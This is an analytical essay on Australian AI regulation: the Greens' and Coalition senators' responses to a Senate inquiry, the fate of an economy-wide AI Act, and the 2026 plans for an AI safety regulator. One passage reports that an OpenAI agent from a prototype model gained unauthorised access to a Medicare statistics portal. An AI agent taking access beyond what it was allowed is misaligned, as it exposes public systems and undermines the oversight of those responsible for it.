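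He made similar demands in 2026. On 17 July, in the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026), he called for an independent regulator with "strong statutory powers", mandatory guardrails, and legislated protections for children, workers and creators. On 7 September the Australian Greens (2026) made him their spokesperson on AI, and he called for an AI Act and a Minister for AI. He argued that responsibility was spread across government and too many laws. A minister might fix the coordination problem, but new powers over AI companies would require legislation.

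The Greens were therefore now campaigning for the majority's main recommendation, which their November comments had not addressed. They were also calling for a regulator that neither they nor the majority had named in 2024.

### The fate of Option 3

The government was moving away from an economy-wide AI Act during the same period. Ed Husic, the minister who released the guardrails paper, lost his place in the ministry after the May 2025 election. His successor, Tim Ayres, released the National AI Plan that December. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, left existing agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. The government added an AI Safety Institute to advise them and test models.

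Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger" and accused Labor of abandoning the guardrails, according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*. He was right that it had no power to punish anyone. The government confirmed in April 2026 that the institute, which has A$29.8 million in funding over four years, "will not be a regulator".

The April response also contained no commitment to an AI Act. Husic still wanted one, but Ayres told Australia's ABC News (2026) that he was "yet to be persuaded" about an act developed in 2026. He thought existing law gave enough protection if regulators enforced it properly.

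Binding rules returned with the mandatory standards of July 2026, but Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, aimed them mainly at large data centres and AI training. Albanese said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. An analysis by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, described this approach as softer than mandatory guardrails but in line with international trends. Its description of those trends is a further reason to doubt that other countries were all moving towards an AI Act.

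A security incident then pushed the government further. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal but did not compromise personal data. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach.

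To operate in Australia, frontier AI companies would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent assessments. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and the new regulator would enforce the duties (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

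The announced duties are narrower than Option 3 because they apply only to the companies behind the most advanced models, not to high-risk AI across the economy. If a bank uses a biased CV-screening tool from a small software firm to reject job applicants, Option 3 could have placed duties on both the bank and the firm, but the new regulator would probably have no role. The announced duties also have no equivalent of the guardrails on human oversight and on challenging a decision, which would have helped a rejected applicant most.

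The new plan is better suited to incidents like the Medicare breach because its duties would apply during development, and the agent came from a prototype model still in training. The guardrails also included testing before release, but the department had designed them mainly for high-risk uses, and nobody had yet used the prototype for one.

The plan would give Shoebridge a regulator with statutory powers, but not the AI Act he wanted. It is unclear how independent the regulator would be. Early reports on the announcement, including The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), quoted no response from the Greens.

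The government has not settled the penalties. The review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), the AI and security expert Olivia Shen pointed to the government's proposed duty of care for social media companies, which has a maximum fine of A$109.2 million. A fine of that size might not worry the largest AI companies, but Shen also warned that companies could leave a market as small as Australia if the risk became too great.

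ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story on the American network's site, described the regulator as a plan, though it has also been described as already established. The standards it would enforce were not yet law, and the government still had to decide which companies would count as frontier developers.

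## How the Greens' comments differed from the Coalition's dissent

The Greens thought the committee had recommended too little. The two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, also wanted faster action on AI, but through existing law where possible. Although they dissented, the Coalition senators opposed only one of the final report's thirteen recommendations outright.

McGrath had called for an AI inquiry before this one existed. On 18 March 2024, he said in *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2024) that Labor and the Greens had voted down his motion for a joint select committee of both houses of parliament. He accused them of sticking "their head in a bucket of sand". Eight days later the Senate created its own committee, led by Labor and the Greens, so the two parties probably objected to the form of his inquiry rather than to holding one.

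### The case against the government

McGrath and Reynolds began their *Dissenting report* with the dangers of AI. They wanted AI policy to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without giving up the jobs and productivity growth that AI could bring.

They argued that large language models learn from huge amounts of data, some of it personal, and could reveal one person's private details in an answer to someone else. They also argued that models could repeat the biases in their data on a mass scale. On intellectual property, they complained about how Meta, Amazon and Google replied when asked whether they trained on copyrighted works. The companies had either not answered, said they could not build the models otherwise, or said they had used too much data to know. On national security, they cited the Department of Home Affairs and warned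 that foreign actors could use AI and Australians' personal data to target individuals.

McGrath and Reynolds accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" about these threats in the two years since ChatGPT's release. They cited the industry department's admission in January 2024 that existing laws were inadequate.

The accusation is false, because by then the government had published a voluntary safety standard, appointed a temporary expert group and consulted on mandatory guardrails. The Australian Government says it also amended the Criminal Code in August 2024 to clarify that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover material made or altered with AI. McGrath and Reynolds discussed the guardrails paper and a government bill on electoral deepfakes in the same document as the accusation. They could fairly have complained that two years of consultation had produced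 no general law on AI harms.

### An AI Act as a last resort

McGrath and Reynolds did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but they thought it would inevitably reduce productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero. They therefore wanted parliament to use an act only to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not.

The Coalition senators relied on three submissions that the majority had also quoted. The Financial Services Council did not want the AI industry "unduly burdened with red tape", particularly where industry rules already dealt with the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia said the government could adapt the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law, and recommended a review of how well they worked for AI. DIGI called for strengthening existing rules first.

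The Coalition's position had better evidence behind it than this. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry had warned that the EU's AI Act overlapped significantly with its data protection law and could make firms meet duplicate requirements. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay, who unlike businesses had no compliance costs to avoid, took a similar view.

The guardrails paper, which the Senate committee cited, gives the strongest reply. Many existing laws assume that a human acts and decides, so it can be unclear whether the developer or the user of an AI system is responsible for harm. People may also be unable to enforce their rights if they cannot find out how the system works. For example, discrimination law already protects a woman rejected by a biased CV-screening tool, but she may not know that software rejected her, and the employer may not know how the vendor trained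 it. Parliament could fix this in employment law, but the same problem arises with loans, insurance and rental applications, and one act could deal with all of them.

The "last resort" test is also hard to apply. Parliament can amend existing laws to cover almost anything, so on a literal reading no gap would ever require an AI Act. McGrath and Reynolds did not suggest a practical test, which could be based on how many statutes parliament would have to amend, or on whether any existing regulator covers the companies that build the models.

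The Coalition senators also gave no evidence that an AI Act would reduce productivity. An act for high-risk AI would not affect most other uses. The government had attributed Australia's slow adoption of AI partly to low public trust, so good rules might encourage firms and customers to use it more. That benefit is uncertain too, but because it is possible, "invariably" is too strong a word for the harm.

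### Verdicts on the majority's recommendations

McGrath and Reynolds argued that a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles for identifying them were robust enough. The dispute over payroll software suggests that a list would still be useful, because the department's principles allowed a disagreement that a list could have settled. The senators also used this argument to avoid saying whether large language models should count as high-risk, even though they had just described the dangers of those models over several paragraphs.

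Recommendation 5, on AI at work, was the one the Coalition senators opposed outright. They objected to treating all uses of AI by "people at work" as high-risk, but the majority had proposed covering only AI that affects people's *rights* at work. That would include an employer who uses AI to choose whom to dismiss, but not an office worker who tidies up an email with a chatbot. The concern about red tape was still reasonable, because the majority wanted to include any use that "may impact" those rights.

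To show what was at stake, they cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy. Their source, named only in a footnote, was Steven Worrall, a corporate vice-president at Microsoft, which sells AI products. The Productivity Commission had also mentioned A$115 billion, but as one estimate of what generative AI could add by 2030, and warned that robust forecasts were difficult. The jobs figure doesn't subtract the jobs that AI replaces. Neither figure is an estimate of what recommendation 5 would cost.

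They supported applying work health and safety law to AI, but only for "legitimate" risks. They also supported government consultation on further workplace rules, but did not want the government to require firms already following the law to consult employees about AI. This exception may be narrower than it looks, since health and safety law already requires employers to consult workers about risks.

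On creative work, the senators opposed breaches of copyright and supported urgent consultation on how to pay creators. They called on AI developers to be open about their use of copyrighted works, but did not say whether the law should require it.

The Greens withheld judgment on automated decisions because the Attorney-General's Department had just published a consultation paper on their use by government. Waiting was reasonable, though the government had already accepted the main proposals in principle. The Greens supported coordinated planning for AI infrastructure in a single sentence, without commenting on energy or water.

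### Free speech and election deepfakes

Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds had already attached a *Dissenting report* to the interim report in October. They judged the interim report's election proposals against four principles, including equal treatment of political participants and freedom of political communication. The senators did not oppose voluntary watermarking codes in principle, but reserved their final position until after the American election. They welcomed a review of deepfake rules but refused to support rushed legislation, especially if it restricted speech.

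They strongly opposed designing AI election laws to fit with the government's misinformation bill and its planned rules on truth in political advertising. They argued that separating truth from falsehood was "an inherently subjective process" that the government should leave to the public.

This argument works better against the misinformation bill than against a ban on deepfakes, because whether a candidate said the words in a video is usually a question of fact, unlike whether a tax change will raise rents, which is open to debate. The Greens' proposed ban also exempted satire and fair criticism. The two parties disagreed about haste as well. The Coalition senators feared that "the cure will be worse than the disease", while Shoebridge was willing to rush a law.

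By November, McGrath and Reynolds were more confident that the danger was not urgent. They relied on the committee's finding that AI had not significantly affected the American election. They agreed to the review and to applying the mandatory guardrails in elections, but now opposed the voluntary codes.

The Coalition senators' best argument was about definitions. The government's electoral bill would have required a special statement on election material substantially or entirely created or modified with "digital technology", a term the bill did not define except to say that it included AI. If the term covered predictive text or retouched photos, parties might put the statement on all their material to be safe, and voters would learn nothing from it. This is a serious problem for a compulsory label, but a much weaker reason to reject a voluntary code. The guardrails the senators wanted to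 apply in elections would also need a definition of AI.

### Comparing the two documents

The Coalition senators wrote 93 numbered paragraphs and went through the committee's recommendations one by one. The Australian Greens wrote 17 paragraphs, mostly to explain four new requests. In its 2026 reply, the Australian Government said the Coalition "did not provide any alternate recommendations". The dissent did not present any formally, but it did propose amending existing laws first, which was a clear alternative to Option 3. By 2026 the government's own position was close to this, though it did not credit the dissent.

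| Subject | Coalition senators | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Only as a last resort | Not mentioned |
| High-risk AI | Define it by principles alone | The focus on it neglects everyday uses |
| AI at work | Not all of it is high-risk | Brief mention of workforce transition |
| Creative work | Respect copyright, consult on payment | Guidance against unfair contracts |
| Automated decisions | Wait for the consultation | Support the majority, add a "better off" test |
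| Sovereign capability | Important, but no proposal | Part of a national strategy |
| Data centres | Coordinated planning | Detailed environmental roadmap |
| National security | A severe risk | Not mentioned |

Both parties sided with creators, but their proposals would have helped different people. The openness the Coalition wanted would help a novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books. The Greens' guidance on contracts would be more useful to a voice actor who signed away his recordings years ago.

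The Greens and the Coalition both valued sovereign capability too, perhaps for different reasons. McGrath had described AI as a threat to national sovereignty, whereas the Greens wanted Australia to lead in "human-centred and environmentally-responsible AI".

Both the Greens and the Coalition senators were impatient, but the Coalition senators were much harsher, calling the government's inaction "a disgrace". The Greens only asked for the right rules "soon", and were disappointed with the committee's report rather than with ministers.

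### An example: software that logs keystrokes

The parties' differences on workplace AI are easier to see in an example. An insurer records every keystroke its claims staff make, an AI system turns the records into productivity scores, and managers use the scores to decide who gets a warning.

The Australian Senate committee defined AI as a system that generates predictive outputs, such as forecasts or recommendations, without explicit programming. The recording software alone would probably not qualify, but the scoring system could. Under the majority's recommendations, the scoring would be high-risk if it affected workers' rights. The insurer could then have to test the system, keep a human in control and let staff challenge their scores. Health and safety law would also require the insurer to reduce risks to its staff's health.

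The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, told the inquiry that workplace surveillance leads to overwork, stress and burnout. The majority described AI surveillance at work as "invasive and dehumanising" but did not recommend banning it. It left open whether workers needed new rights against excessive surveillance.

McGrath and Reynolds singled out the council's submission as "overly liberal" in describing workplace risks. They rejected its view that keystroke and email monitoring was "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights". But the council had used those words about AI-driven surveillance in general, which it said also included tracking workers with cameras and collecting data on their emotions. The senators did not respond to the evidence about stress and burnout, so it is unclear whether they would have considered these "legitimate" risks that the insurer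 had to reduce.

The Coalition's preferred approach might still have covered the insurer's scoring system. The department had said that automated evaluation of workers' performance could be high-risk under its principles, even without a list.

The Australian Greens did not mention workplace surveillance, but that does not mean they approved of it. Shoebridge did not dissent from the majority's workplace recommendations, and the Greens later proposed a tribunal division to review AI plans at work. Their "better off" test would not help the claims staff, because it applies to decisions made without human intervention and here the managers decide. The test might apply if the software issued the warnings itself, but the Greens justified it with Robodebt and probably had government decisions in mind.

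### The Coalition's position in 2026

The Coalition got its joint select committee in August 2026, more than two years after McGrath's motion. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, shadow ministers Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for the idea. They said the committee would examine the adequacy of existing laws, data sovereignty, and the effects of AI on national security, productivity and living standards.

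They neither endorsed an AI Act nor ruled one out. This is consistent with the 2024 dissent, since parliament would have to review existing laws before it could know which gaps remained. Andrew Hastie, the shadow minister for industry, had also discussed Albanese's AI plans in a July radio interview, which 2GB summarised in *'We will miss out'* (2026), a title quoting him. The August statement came before the government announced its planned AI safety regulator in November, so it does not show whether the Coalition would vote for one.
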